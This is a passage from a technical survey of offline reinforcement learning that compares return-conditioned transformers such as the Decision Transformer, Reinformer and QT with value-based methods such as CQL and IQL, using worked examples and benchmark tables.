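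No recorded episode completes a task from its beginning, so any success from there beats the best recorded episode with the same start. If the demonstrators had chained the two phases at their recorded success rates, they would have succeeded about 36%, 42% and 54% of the time. MBRCSL also did better than this, but the last two comparisons are uncertain because there were only four seeds.

Plain cloning succeeded 61% of the time on the last task without any reward information. As on stitch-easy, average behaviour in the first phase leads to the state where the second phase begins, so most of the stitching on that task came from the clone. MBRCSL's improvement over cloning is clearest on the first task, where cloning usually failed.

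The method depends on the quality of its simulator. COMBO, a value-learning method that also uses a learned simulator, scored zero on all three robot tasks, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate predictions were responsible. They leave random environments as an open problem. Keeping only the imagined episodes with the highest returns would also favour those that succeeded by luck in the simulator, and a policy trained on them could learn to take the same bad gambles as a Decision Transformer conditioned on too high a return.

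## Can a model be trained to aim for the best achievable return?

A sequence model can learn to set its own target, the highest return-to-go that the training data supports from the current state, so the user doesn't have to guess one. In deterministic tasks this usually beats ordinary return conditioning, by a few points on robot running tasks and by much more in mazes. When outcomes depend on chance, this is the wrong target, because the highest recorded return may be higher than any policy can achieve on average.

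### Estimating a maximum by regression

The maximising courier robot could look up the best return-to-go on record. A neural network mostly meets states that never recur exactly, so it has to estimate the maximum from similar ones. Ordinary regression can't do this, because minimising the squared error leads to the average. *Expectile regression* makes the error lopsided. If $g$ is the recorded return-to-go and $\hat g$ the prediction, the loss is

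$$L_m = \left|\,m - \mathbb{1}(g < \hat g)\,\right|\,(g - \hat g)^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. A prediction that is too low gets the weight $m$, and one that is too high gets $1 - m$. At $m = 0.5$ the two weights are equal and the answer is the average. At $m = 0.99$, predicting too low costs 99 times as much as predicting too high by the same amount.

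Suppose a quarter of the recorded returns from some state are 1 and the rest are 0. The loss is smallest where the two pulls balance:

$$m \cdot \tfrac14 (1 - \hat g) = (1 - m) \cdot \tfrac34\, \hat g$$

The table gives the solution for several settings, along with the case where only 1% of the returns are 1.

| Setting $m$ | Estimate if 25% of returns are 1 | Estimate if 1% of returns are 1 |
|---|---|---|
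| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.91 |

The rarer high returns are, the closer $m$ has to be to 1. But if $m$ is very close to 1, a few outlier episodes can determine the estimate.

### Reinformer

Reinformer, which Zhuang and colleagues built on this loss, reorders the Decision Transformer's tokens so that the state comes first, then the return-to-go, then the action. The network predicts the maximum return-to-go at each state token and the action at each return token. Training adds the expectile loss to the usual imitation loss with equal weight. At run time the model predicts a return, feeds that prediction back in to predict an action, and never uses the rewards it receives.

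Zhuang and colleagues prove that, as $m$ approaches 1, the predicted return approaches the highest return in the data and never exceeds it. In the maze with two crossing episodes, the model should therefore predict 0 at the entrance and go to the junction, where its prediction should rise to 1 and lead it to the goal.

This account leaves out the history problem that Reinformer shares with the Decision Transformer. The theorem's maximum is over episodes that share both the current state and the recent history, so a model that used its full history would still predict 0 at the junction. Reinformer can solve the maze only if its history is short or the network generalises across histories.

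The table shows average scores on four groups of D4RL tasks, each over five seeds.

| Tasks | Plain cloning | Decision Transformer | Reinformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots (9 datasets) | 51.9 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Maze2D (3) | 1.2 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 33.7 | 46.2 |
| Kitchen (3) | 51.5 | not reported | 66.2 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| AntMaze (4) | 35.7 | 31.6 | 43.5 | not reported | 81.4 |

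On the running robots, Reinformer beat the best single demonstrator on seven of the nine datasets, one more than the original Decision Transformer did. It passed the best recorded episode only on Walker2d medium-expert. The margin there was 0.2 points, less than the spread between seeds. More than a third of its gain over the Decision Transformer came from one dataset, Hopper medium.

The maze results are stronger. Zhuang and colleagues appear to use the same Maze2D datasets as Yamagata and colleagues, since the two papers list identical scores for the relabelled Decision Transformer. If so, Reinformer beat the best recorded episode in all three mazes, scoring 57 against 21 in the small maze, 86 against 13 in the medium and 47 against 17 in the large. However, these episodes are easy to beat, as noted earlier, and Reinformer's score in the medium maze varied by 31 points between seeds.

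In AntMaze, the two medium-sized datasets contain no complete route from the start to the goal, so any success there requires stitching. Reinformer succeeded 13% and 11% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the Decision Transformer. Reinformer therefore beat every recorded episode from that start, but IQL, which learns values by bootstrapping, succeeded about 80% of the time. The AntMaze figures are the best scores reached during training, so they overstate the performance of all the methods Zhuang and colleagues ran.

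To check that the predicted target was responsible, Zhuang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed target, the highest return in the dataset, and kept the same trained network. Scores with the predicted target were 19% higher than with the fixed one on the two small AntMaze datasets and 70% higher on the two medium ones. Scores also generally rose with the setting $m$, but on some tasks they fell at 0.999, where the predictions exceeded the returns that the robot went on to earn.

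### Dropping the consistency rule

Reinformer came with a theorem about its predictions but none about the policy that follows them. Liu and colleagues supply one in their method, Reinforced RCSL, where RCSL stands for return-conditioned supervised learning. It drops the consistency rule from the 2022 guarantee, because in a deterministic environment that rule ties the model to the total of some recorded episode. At every step, the target is instead the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state at that step:

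$$f^*(s, h) = \max \{\, g_h : \text{a recorded episode passes through } s \text{ at step } h \,\}$$

Their theorem states that the resulting policy earns at least as much as ordinary conditioning with any consistent target. The model's first action comes from a best recorded episode, so completing that episode would match the best that ordinary conditioning can do. At the next state, the best return-to-go on record is at least as high as the return from the rest of that episode, and it may be higher because another episode passed through the same state. The same holds at every later step, so the model's return is never lower than that of ordinary conditioning and is sometimes higher.

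Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-step task with a single state. In each of the three recorded episodes, the demonstrator repeats one action.

| Action | Step 1 reward | Step 2 reward | Step 3 reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 65 | 15 | 1 | 81 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75 |

An ordinary conditioned model can earn at most 81. Reinforced RCSL finds that the best return-to-go is 81 at the first step, 35 at the second and 15 at the third. These returns belong to B, C and C, which together earn 100.

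That beats every recorded episode, but the sequence A, C, C earns 105. At the first step the method compares the recorded totals, 81 for B and 80 for A, and ignores its own later switch to C. Liu and colleagues call this policy the "in-distribution optimal stitched policy", which is misleading because it can fall short of the best stitched policy. In the earlier coin-tossing task with 20 steps and 1,000 episodes, the same rule would average about 19 points, compared with about 17 for the best recorded episode and 20 for the optimum.

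A multi-step version closes this gap by rewriting the labels. It goes through each episode backwards and replaces the return-to-go at step $h$ with

$$\tilde g_h = r_h + \max\left(f^*(s_{h+1}, h+1),\ \tilde g_{h+1}\right)$$

In the example, one pass changes the first-step labels for A, B and C from 80, 81 and 75 to 105, 100 and 75, so the model starts with A and earns 105. Longer tasks can need more passes, each using the maxima from the previous pass. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with episodes of $H$ steps, $H - 1$ passes always produce the best stitched policy.

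This is more accurately described as supervised learning that includes dynamic programming, although they present it as supervised learning catching up with dynamic programming. Each pass computes the value of a step from the value of the next one, and in their proof they describe the repeated passes as exactly dynamic programming in a deterministic environment. The rule closely resembles the relabelling of Yamagata and colleagues, but uses a recorded maximum instead of the value learned by CQL.

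### How much the better target gains in practice

The single-step method still needs a lot of data. Its guarantee requires the best return-to-go to be reasonably common in each state it visits, and the loss shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, the same rate as for ordinary conditioning.

A network also has to estimate the maximum, and Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in using expectiles for this. At the second step of their example, the recorded returns-to-go are 10, 16 and 35. The 0.99 expectile is about 34.6, which never occurred in the data, so a lookup table would have no entry for it. *Quantile regression*, which uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, gives exactly 35 when the quantile is set high enough. A real network would probably treat 34.6 and 35 alike, so the flaw matters more in theory than in practice.

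They tested different settings in a simulated point maze. Some episodes started on the left and reached the goal, and others started at the bottom and only moved upwards. When 10% of the episodes reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 produced a policy that joined the two routes, but 0.85 didn't. When only 1% reached the goal, the setting had to be 0.99, and 0.90 failed. Both kinds of regression gave these results, which fit the earlier arithmetic about rare returns.

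Liu and colleagues tested the learned target on the nine running-robot datasets, first by adding it to RvS, the feed-forward model. Plain RvS averaged 58 with the best of three fixed targets. The learned target raised that to 65 with expectiles and 67 with quantiles. Adding it to a Decision Transformer raised the average only from 74.7 to 76.5. The Decision Transformer with the learned target also passed the best recorded episode only on Walker2d medium-expert, by half a point.

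On the four AntMaze datasets, the Decision Transformer's average rose from 28 to 35, but it succeeded less than 4% of the time in the medium mazes. The theorem guarantees only that the new policy is no worse. One likely reason the gains are modest is that a robot's exact state almost never recurs, so few recorded episodes share a state and the network has to estimate which ones nearly do.

### Where the theorem fails

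The argument for Reinforced RCSL fails when transitions are random. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a safe 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1, the state the gamble leads to now depends on chance. The highest return-to-go recorded at the start is 1, so Reinforced RCSL always gambles and averages 0.1.

An ordinary model with a target of 0.9 still earns 0.9. Its target is consistent because it stays at 0.9 after the first step, which gives no reward, and drops to 0 after the reward arrives. So the policy that is at least as good according to the theorem earns a ninth as much.

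The theorem's statement does not require a deterministic environment. Liu and colleagues define their general setting with random transitions, and only the rewards are fixed by the state and action. But the proof relies on the 2022 result that a consistent target is earned exactly, which holds only in a deterministic environment, and it treats each action as leading to a single next state. Determinism is an explicit condition of the multi-step theorem and of the guarantee for quantile regression.

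Another of their theorems covers random environments, but it guarantees only that, with enough data, the learned policy approaches the one defined by the maximum return, which in this example always gambles. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the policy the method aims for can be "arbitrarily suboptimal" when the environment is random.

Imperfect estimation can hide the failure. If the demonstrators chose the two actions equally often, an expectile at 0.99 gives a target of about 0.92, which is closer to the safe 0.9 than to 1, so a network might well take the safe action. At 0.999 the target is 0.99, close enough to 1 that the gamble looks right again. The policy therefore gets worse as the estimate approaches the true maximum. Reinformer has the same weakness because it learns the same kind of target. Luck-independent labels would avoid it by giving the gamble its average return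 of 0.1 before the maximum is taken.

### Conditioning on values instead of returns

Another way to average out luck is to condition on a *Q-value*, the expected future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Many methods learn Q-values by bootstrapping, but two recent ones estimate them directly from what happened later in the recorded episodes.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, call their version GCReinSL. It targets tasks with a goal to reach, where the Q-value is the probability of reaching the goal, with later arrivals counting for less. The method works in three steps:

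1. A generative network learns how likely each goal is to follow each recorded state and action.
2. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the goal and that probability. Expectile regression learns the highest probability among the recorded actions.
3. At run time the model predicts that highest probability and then the action that goes with it.

In the gambling example, with rewards in place of goals, the two actions would have values of 0.9 and 0.1, so the maximum would be 0.9 and the model would take the safe action.

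The stitching argument is less secure. Lei and colleagues use a maze like the earlier one and put the probability of reaching the goal from the entrance at one half, because one of the two episodes that pass through the junction reaches it. This is correct if a single demonstrator without memory produced both episodes. But no recorded episode leads from the entrance to the goal, so the generative network might learn a probability of 0. To learn one half, the network must either generalise or have enough data that a demonstrator sometimes switches routes at the junction by chance.

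*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can compute probabilities exactly, whereas the generative network in GCReinSL only approximates them. QHyer also combines attention with Mamba, a recurrent component that compresses the history and can vary how much it keeps depending on the input.

The table collects AntMaze success rates from the papers. IQL has a range because the two papers list different figures for it.

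| Maze | Decision Transformer | Reinformer | GCReinSL | QHyer | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.5 | 84.4 | 80.1 | 98.4 | 84.0–87.5 |
| Small, diverse | 60.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 97.1 | 62.2–79.5 |
| Medium, play | 0.8 | 13.2 | 49.0 | 92.2 | 71.2–78.5 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.5 | 10.6 | 51.7 | 94.0 | 70.0–83.5 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.4 | 38.2 | 44.2 | 39.6–53.5 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.4 | 30.2 | 57.5 | 47.5–53.0 |

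In the medium mazes, where the data contain no complete route, GCReinSL succeeded about half the time and QHyer more than 90% of the time. Both clearly beat every recorded episode from the same start. QHyer's total also beats IQL's under either set of figures, so stitching doesn't require bootstrapping.

Unlike Reinformer, QHyer receives the goal as an input, which accounts for part of its advantage. Its architecture also helps. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, Lei and colleagues kept the Q-values fixed and changed only the network. The success rate was 74% with attention alone, 80% with Mamba alone and 84% with both. In a separate test, results were worst without the Q-values and next worst when the flow was replaced with the kind of network GCReinSL uses.

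Both methods average over random outcomes when they estimate Q-values, but QHyer's theorems assume deterministic transitions. Lei and colleagues note that Reinforced RCSL makes the same assumption, and they call random transitions an open problem. Their test environments are also deterministic, so nobody has yet shown that the averaging works in practice.

### Outdoing four route-planning heuristics

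The clearest comparison between a maximising model and its demonstrator comes from the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Ohigashi and Hamada (2026), in *Offline Decision Transformers for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, used four standard heuristics as demonstrators:

- *Nearest neighbour* always goes to the closest unvisited city.
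- *Nearest insertion* and *farthest insertion* build up a tour by adding one city at a time.
- *Simulated annealing* makes random changes to a tour and gradually stops accepting bad ones.

An episode is one tour, and its return is minus the tour's length. For each heuristic and each number of cities, Ohigashi and Hamada trained a separate model on a million random maps. The model predicts a return for the map with an expectile setting of 0.99, then chooses cities one by one. A target set by hand would work badly because the shortest possible tour differs from map to map.

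They tested each model on 10,000 new maps. The table shows the percentage by which the tours were longer than the optimum. The clone is the same network with the return input fixed at zero in training and testing.

| Heuristic | Cities | Heuristic's own tours | Clone | Maximising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 20 | 17.24 | 17.28 | 16.73 |
| | 50 | 22.73 | 22.74 | 22.60 |
| | 100 | 24.81 | 24.75 | 24.76 |
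| Nearest insertion | 20 | 13.24 | 12.26 | 6.43 |
| | 50 | 19.12 | 18.20 | 14.98 |
| | 100 | 21.77 | 22.00 | 19.84 |
| Farthest insertion | 20 | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| | 50 | 5.62 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| | 100 | 7.62 | 5.22 | 4.73 |
| Simulated annealing | 20 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| | 50 | 4.41 | 2.93 | 2.39 |
| | 100 | 12.36 | 10.31 | 6.07 |

The maximising model beat the heuristic it was trained on in all twelve rows. Each model has a single demonstrator, so this result meets the first two yardsticks. The third doesn't quite apply, because a new map has no recorded tours. No model learned from all four heuristics together, so the experiment doesn't test whether one network can combine their strengths, but at each size the model trained on the best heuristic beat all four.

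Much of the improvement comes from imitation alone. The clone also beat farthest insertion and simulated annealing at every size, and with farthest insertion on 100 cities it achieved more than four-fifths of the maximising model's gain. This is probably because a network trained on many tours learns a heuristic's usual choices and drops its less consistent mistakes. The return matters most with nearest insertion on 20 cities, where the clone gained one percentage point and the maximising model gained nearly seven.

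Training on nearest-neighbour data gave almost no improvement, and on 100 cities the clone did very slightly better than the maximising model. This heuristic always follows one fixed rule, so its data contain few better decisions for the model to select when given a high target.

Ohigashi and Hamada also varied the expectile setting. With nearest insertion on 20 cities, the excess length was 13.09% at 0.5, 11.02% at 0.7 and 6.43% at 0.99. At 0.5 the model targets an average tour and performs about as well as the heuristic. Even at 0.99 the predicted return was too low for this heuristic, since adding a constant to it reduced the excess to 3.94%, although they chose that constant using the test maps.

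## What does a learned value function add?

A learned value function can credit an early action with the best continuation found anywhere in the dataset, rather than the one that followed it. The strongest sequence models that use one beat the best recorded episode on most of the D4RL running datasets, which ordinary return conditioning almost never does. But training can fail badly, and researchers have to tune it for each task.

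### Working backwards through three legs

Suppose the courier's route has a third leg from the far bank to the customer, either along the main street (2 points) or through the park (5 points). The record contains three trips.

| Trip | First leg | Second leg | Third leg | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | track (6) | bridge (2) | street (2) | 10 |
| 2 | road (2) | ferry (4) | street (2) | 8 |
| 3 | road (2) | bridge (2) | park (5) | 9 |

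Each trip contains one good choice and two poor ones. Dynamic programming starts at the end and applies one rule to every recorded action:

$$Q(s, a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum covers the actions on record there.

1. At the far bank, the street is worth 2 and the park 5.
2. At the riverbank, the bridge is worth 2 + 5 = 7 and the ferry 4 + 5 = 9.
3. At the depot, the road is worth 2 + 9 = 11 and the track 6 + 9 = 15.

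A robot that takes the highest-valued action in each state follows the best stitched policy and earns 15, against 10 for the best recorded episode. A model that aims for the highest recorded return-to-go would earn only 13, because it would choose the bridge at the riverbank. The one rider who took the ferry then walked down the street and earned 6 points from the riverbank onward, while a rider who took the bridge earned 7.

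### Why the values become unstable offline

The rule is safe as long as the maximum covers only recorded actions. If it also covers untried ones, the overestimates described earlier enter the calculation and spread back to the values of earlier actions. Suppose a neural network estimates that an untried towpath from the far bank is worth 9, when it is closed and worth nothing. The estimated value of the ferry rises to 13 and that of the track to 19. The robot earns 10 points instead of the predicted 19.

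Values also drift upwards when the errors average zero. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The larger estimate is 7 three times in four and 3 otherwise, so it averages 6, which is one point too high. If every state offers such a choice, passing the larger estimate back adds another point at each step, and after 100 steps the starting value is about 100 points too high.

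A common remedy is to bootstrap less often. An *n-step* target adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + V(s_{t+n})$$

The recorded rewards carry no estimation error, but they reflect the demonstrator's later choices. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, illustrate the problem with a small grid and two poor recorded paths. Three-step targets assign a negative value to a square on the best route, because the recorded path through that square soon ran into a penalty. The same problem arises in the courier example, where a two-step target at the riverbank wrongly ranks the bridge (7) above the ferry (6), and a three-step target at the depot is the recorded return. Increasing the number of steps $n$ therefore moves the targets from dynamic programming towards return conditioning. Zheng,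 Zhan and Yan's method learns how far to look ahead from each state, and it matched or beat fixed-step methods across 50 offline tasks.

### Searching with the Trajectory Transformer

The Trajectory Transformer uses values only when it chooses actions. It splits each state and action into individual numbers, assigns each number to a bin, and learns to predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. It also predicts each step's reward and return-to-go.

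Janner and colleagues' model plans with *beam search*, which extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps the best few. Language models use beam search to keep the most probable candidates, but this model keeps those with the highest predicted reward plus predicted return-to-go. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence. Because the candidates come from the model's predictions, they tend to resemble recorded behaviour, so the search is less likely to choose an action because its value is overestimated.

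By default, the model predicts the return-to-go that usually followed in the recorded data, so it does no bootstrapping. On the nine running datasets, the better version of the model averaged 78.9, against 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. It beat the best recorded episode only on HalfCheetah medium and medium-expert, by about two points each.

In AntMaze, reward arrives only at the goal, and these simple estimates are too uninformative to guide the search. Janner and colleagues replaced them with the value function from IQL. The combination succeeded 84% of the time across five mazes, compared with 63% for IQL and 12% for the Decision Transformer. In the two medium mazes, where no recorded episode covers the whole route, it succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. Searching with IQL's value function therefore worked better than using the policy IQL derives from that function. However,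 choosing one action can take several seconds. Janner and colleagues suggest that the most practical form of their idea may include dynamic programming.

### Putting values into the training loss

A faster approach is to build the values into the policy during training. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a Decision Transformer alongside a *critic*, a pair of small ordinary networks that estimate Q-values from n-step targets. Simplified to a single step, the transformer's loss is

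$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \pi \rVert^2 - \alpha\, Q(s, \pi), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta}{\text{average } |Q|}$$

where $\pi$ is the action the model predicts. The first term pulls the model towards the recorded action and the second towards actions the critic rates highly. The setting $\eta$ controls the balance. At run time the model, called QT, proposes actions for several target returns and carries out the one with the highest Q-value, so the user doesn't have to find a single good target.

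The second term also lets the model choose actions that aren't in the recorded data. Suppose the demonstrator always pushes with a force of 1, the critic's estimate rises by one point per unit of force, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The loss $(x - 1)^2 - 0.5x$ is smallest at $x = 1.25$, a force the demonstrator never applied. If the critic is right, the model has reached the fifth yardstick; otherwise, it has followed an overestimate. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that the optimal policy never takes an unrecorded action, but their squared-error loss doesn't guarantee this.

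On the running datasets QT averaged 89.8, close to its result in Bai and colleagues' comparison. In the medium and large Maze2D tasks it scored 172 and 240, at least four times CQL's scores and more than ten times those of the best recorded episodes. But in one medium AntMaze task it succeeded 59% of the time, against 70% for IQL, a value-learning method.

The *Value-Guided Decision Transformer*, which Zheng, Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses values to weight the imitation as well:

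$$\mathcal{L} = e^{\beta A}\,\lVert a - \pi \rVert^2 - \lambda\, Q(s, \pi), \qquad A = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Expectile regression sets $V$ somewhat above the average value of the recorded actions, and $\beta$ is 3. A recorded action half a point better than $V$ gets a weight of 4.5, and an action half a point worse gets 0.22, so the model mostly copies the better actions. At run time, the model predicts five steps ahead from each candidate action and adds up the Q-values along the way. This counts later rewards several times, because each Q-value already includes them.

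These components work best together. Over five test tasks, versions with only one component averaged between 52 and 73, a version with both training terms averaged 93, and the full model averaged 103. But on the nine running datasets, the full model averaged 84.1 and beat the best recorded episode on only two, by about a point. Its average is below QT's 89.8, but the main comparison leaves out QT.

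The method also has a short online phase. It starts from a store of the best recorded episodes, runs the model for one episode at a time, and relabels each new episode with the returns the model achieved. New episodes replace the oldest, and training continues with the same loss. The average on the running datasets rose from 84 to 94, and the model then beat the best recorded episode on eight of the nine. As with the 2019 agents, part of that gain comes from new data. The online results contain errors, including a maze success rate of 110%.

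### Predicting values one token at a time

In QT and the Value-Guided Decision Transformer, the transformer is the policy and small networks supply the values. In *Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023), the transformer itself estimates the values. This is difficult for a robot arm because an action consists of several numbers. With seven numbers and 100 bins for each, there are $10^{14}$ possible actions to compare.

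Q-Transformer avoids this by treating each number as a separate time step. It estimates a value for each bin of the first number, picks the best bin, then does the same for the second number given the first, and so on. During training, the target for each number except the last is the highest value available for the next one. The target for the last number is the reward plus the discounted highest value at the next real time step.

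Two further changes stabilise training. The loss pushes the values of untried bins towards 0, the lowest possible return when success earns 1 and failure 0. The target also never falls below the return the recorded episode went on to earn.

Chebotar and colleagues trained Q-Transformer on about 38,000 successful demonstrations by people operating robots, plus 20,000 failed attempts by robots acting alone. They discarded the robots' successes so that it wouldn't see more successful episodes than the imitation baseline, a transformer trained only on the demonstrations. The table shows success rates on real robots.

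| Task type | Tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | IQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place in drawers | 18 | 64% | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| Open and close drawers | 7 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Move an object near a target | 47 | 71% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Average of the three rows | | 56% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Average over the 72 tasks | | 66% | 39% | 43% | 42% |

Chebotar and colleagues describe their figures of 56%, 33%, 27% and 25% as averages over the 72 tasks, but they match the unweighted average of the three rows. When the rows are weighted by number of tasks, Q-Transformer stays well ahead and the Decision Transformer falls from second place to last.

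The Q-Transformer paper concludes that its model improves on human demonstrations, but the model was only shown to beat one trained to imitate them. Every demonstration in the dataset succeeded, so Q-Transformer didn't surpass the recorded human behaviour. Its advantage over imitation also shrank with more good data. With about 115,000 successes and 185,000 failures, Q-Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, imitation 82% and the Decision Transformer 78%, with each model trained only once.

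Performance on a simulated picking task collapsed when either stabilising change, the penalty on untried actions or the use of recorded returns, was removed. Training a transformer by bootstrapping therefore still required the recorded return, the signal that the Decision Transformer relies on.

### When values beat copying an expert

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) show in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that value learning can outperform cloning under certain conditions, even when all the data come from an expert. But if the data match the expert's behaviour exactly and the task has no helpful structure, no offline method can do better than cloning in the worst case. The shortfall of both cloning and value learning then grows in proportion to the *horizon* $H$, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

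A learned value function helps when a task has only a small number of *critical states*, where few actions work. For example, a robot arm can approach a cup in many ways but has to close its gripper in the right place. A clone tries to copy the expert's exact approach, whereas a value learner can use the reward to find any approach that is good enough. The theoretical advantage requires that only about one step in $H$ is critical, so it disappears on a cliff edge, where every step matters. Value learning can also do better if the robot starts from different positions after training than it did in the recorded data.

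Noisy data can help even more, because an expert who sometimes errs also shows what errors lead to. For such data, Kumar and colleagues derive a bound that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$, where $H$ is the horizon. But returns in their setting can't exceed 1, so a bound of $\sqrt{H}$ doesn't rule anything out. Their experiments are better evidence. The table gives success rates for CQL and cloning on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with equal amounts of expert and noisy data.

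| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick and place, open a drawer, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Kumar and colleagues tuned it by diagnosing overfitting and underfitting from the recorded data alone, then adjusting the network. Tuned CQL still did worse than cloning in a large AntMaze with expert data, where it never succeeded and cloning succeeded 5% of the time. The table doesn't show that CQL surpassed its demonstrators, because it compares the learners only with each other, not with the scripted programs that produced the data.

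### How much does the transformer contribute?

Hu and colleagues separated the transformer from the values on Walker2d medium-replay, where the best recorded episode scored 90.0.

| Policy | Where it uses values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | nowhere | 32.3 |
| Plain clone | training and run time | 82.2 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | nowhere | 79.4 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | run time only | 87.6 |
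| Return-conditioned transformer | training only | 97.7 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | training and run time | 98.5 |

Adding a transformer to a policy that already uses values raises the score by 16 points, and adding values to the transformer raises it by 19. Only the versions that combine a transformer with values during training beat the best recorded episode. But when Hu and colleagues replaced the n-step targets with one-step targets, the full model's score fell to 85.6, so the gain also depends on how the critic learns. They chose this dataset partly because QT's improvement on it was large, so the transformer's usual contribution is probably smaller.

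Other expressive policies may perform as well as QT. Diffusion-QL combines a Q-value term with a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It averaged 73.7 across four AntMaze tasks, against 76.5 for QT, but did better on the medium and large mazes.

The transformer is also larger and slower to train. Zheng, Shen and colleagues report about five hours of offline training for their model and one hour for IQL, with 5.2 million parameters against 0.6 million. Their model averaged 84.1 on the running datasets, against 76.5 for IQL, though IQL was ahead on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

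QT loses most of the Decision Transformer's simplicity. It trains a policy, two critics and slowly updated copies of all three, and the weight $\eta$ on the value function ranges from 0.001 to 5 depending on the dataset. On Walker2d medium-replay with ordinary rewards, scores varied only between 88.0 and 98.5 for settings from 0.01 to 3. When all the reward arrived at the end of the episode, a setting of 0.01 scored 78.5 and a setting of 1 scored 7.0. The plain Decision Transformer scored 51.6 on the same data, so a badly weighted value function was far worse than none. An offline user can't run the policy to find out which setting works.

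QT handles delayed rewards when its setting is well chosen. It averaged 68.6 on the six medium and medium-replay datasets, compared with 7.2 for CQL and 50.8 for the Decision Transformer. Omori and colleagues, who otherwise see little reason to use Decision Transformers on robot tasks, cite QT as an example of how transformers can still offer benefits. But their small filtered clone, which has no value function, averaged 65.1 on the same datasets with the same kind of delayed reward.

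## What happens when a model is asked for more than its data contain?

A return-conditioned model rarely outperforms the best episode in its data, even when asked for a higher return. As the requested return rises past that episode's, the achieved return usually levels off and sometimes falls. Models that keep improving have another source of information about which actions are good, usually a learned value function. A theorem guarantees improvement over the demonstrators when actions are weighted by their advantage, but return labels don't generally provide those weights.

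### Requests above the record

If no episode earned the requested return, the reweighting formula for return conditioning gives 0/0. The data then provide no information about which action to take, so the model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

Chen and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer with a wide range of target returns. The achieved return rose with the target on every task, and matched it almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On the Atari game Seaquest, targets above the best return in the data still had an effect, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

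Asking for a higher return than any in the data seems to have only a small effect on benchmark scores. On Seaquest and Qbert, the model was asked for about five times the highest recorded return. Its lead over plain cloning on Seaquest was smaller than the spread between seeds, and on Qbert it scored slightly below the clone.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range of requests on D4RL's running robots. They raised the target in steps of 100 raw points and ran 30 episodes at each target. The table shows the typical gap (the root mean square) between requested and achieved scores, so lower is better.

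| Model | Hopper medium-replay | HalfCheetah medium-replay | HalfCheetah medium | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best recorded episode, for reference* | *98.7* | *42.4* | *45.0* | |
| Decision Transformer | 11.4 | 30.9 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 6.5 | 50.2 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| QT | 39.7 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 34.2 |
| Yang and Zhang's model | 10.1 | 17.8 | 12.4 | 9.0 |

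The Decision Transformer follows requests fairly well on Hopper, where the recorded episodes cover almost the whole scale, and badly on HalfCheetah, where they stop below the halfway mark. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that ignored them and always scored 42.6, the Decision Transformer's usual result on HalfCheetah medium, would have a gap of 29.8. The measured gap is 29.2, so the Decision Transformer behaves almost as if it were ignoring the target.

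The range of requests probably explains most of the difference between this result and the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues found on HalfCheetah medium-replay. Even a model that met every request up to the best recorded episode and then levelled off would have a gap of about 25.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) adds an attention layer to each transformer block to give the return more influence, with the aim of minimising the gap between the target and the actual return. This helped on Hopper, but the gap on HalfCheetah medium-replay was 50. The same model can score 41 on that dataset, and a constant score of 41 would give a gap of only about 30, so its actual return must have collapsed at many of the high targets rather than levelling off. Making a network more sensitive to the return doesn't give it data on how to reach a return that no demonstrator achieved.

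### Letting the model choose a high but possible return

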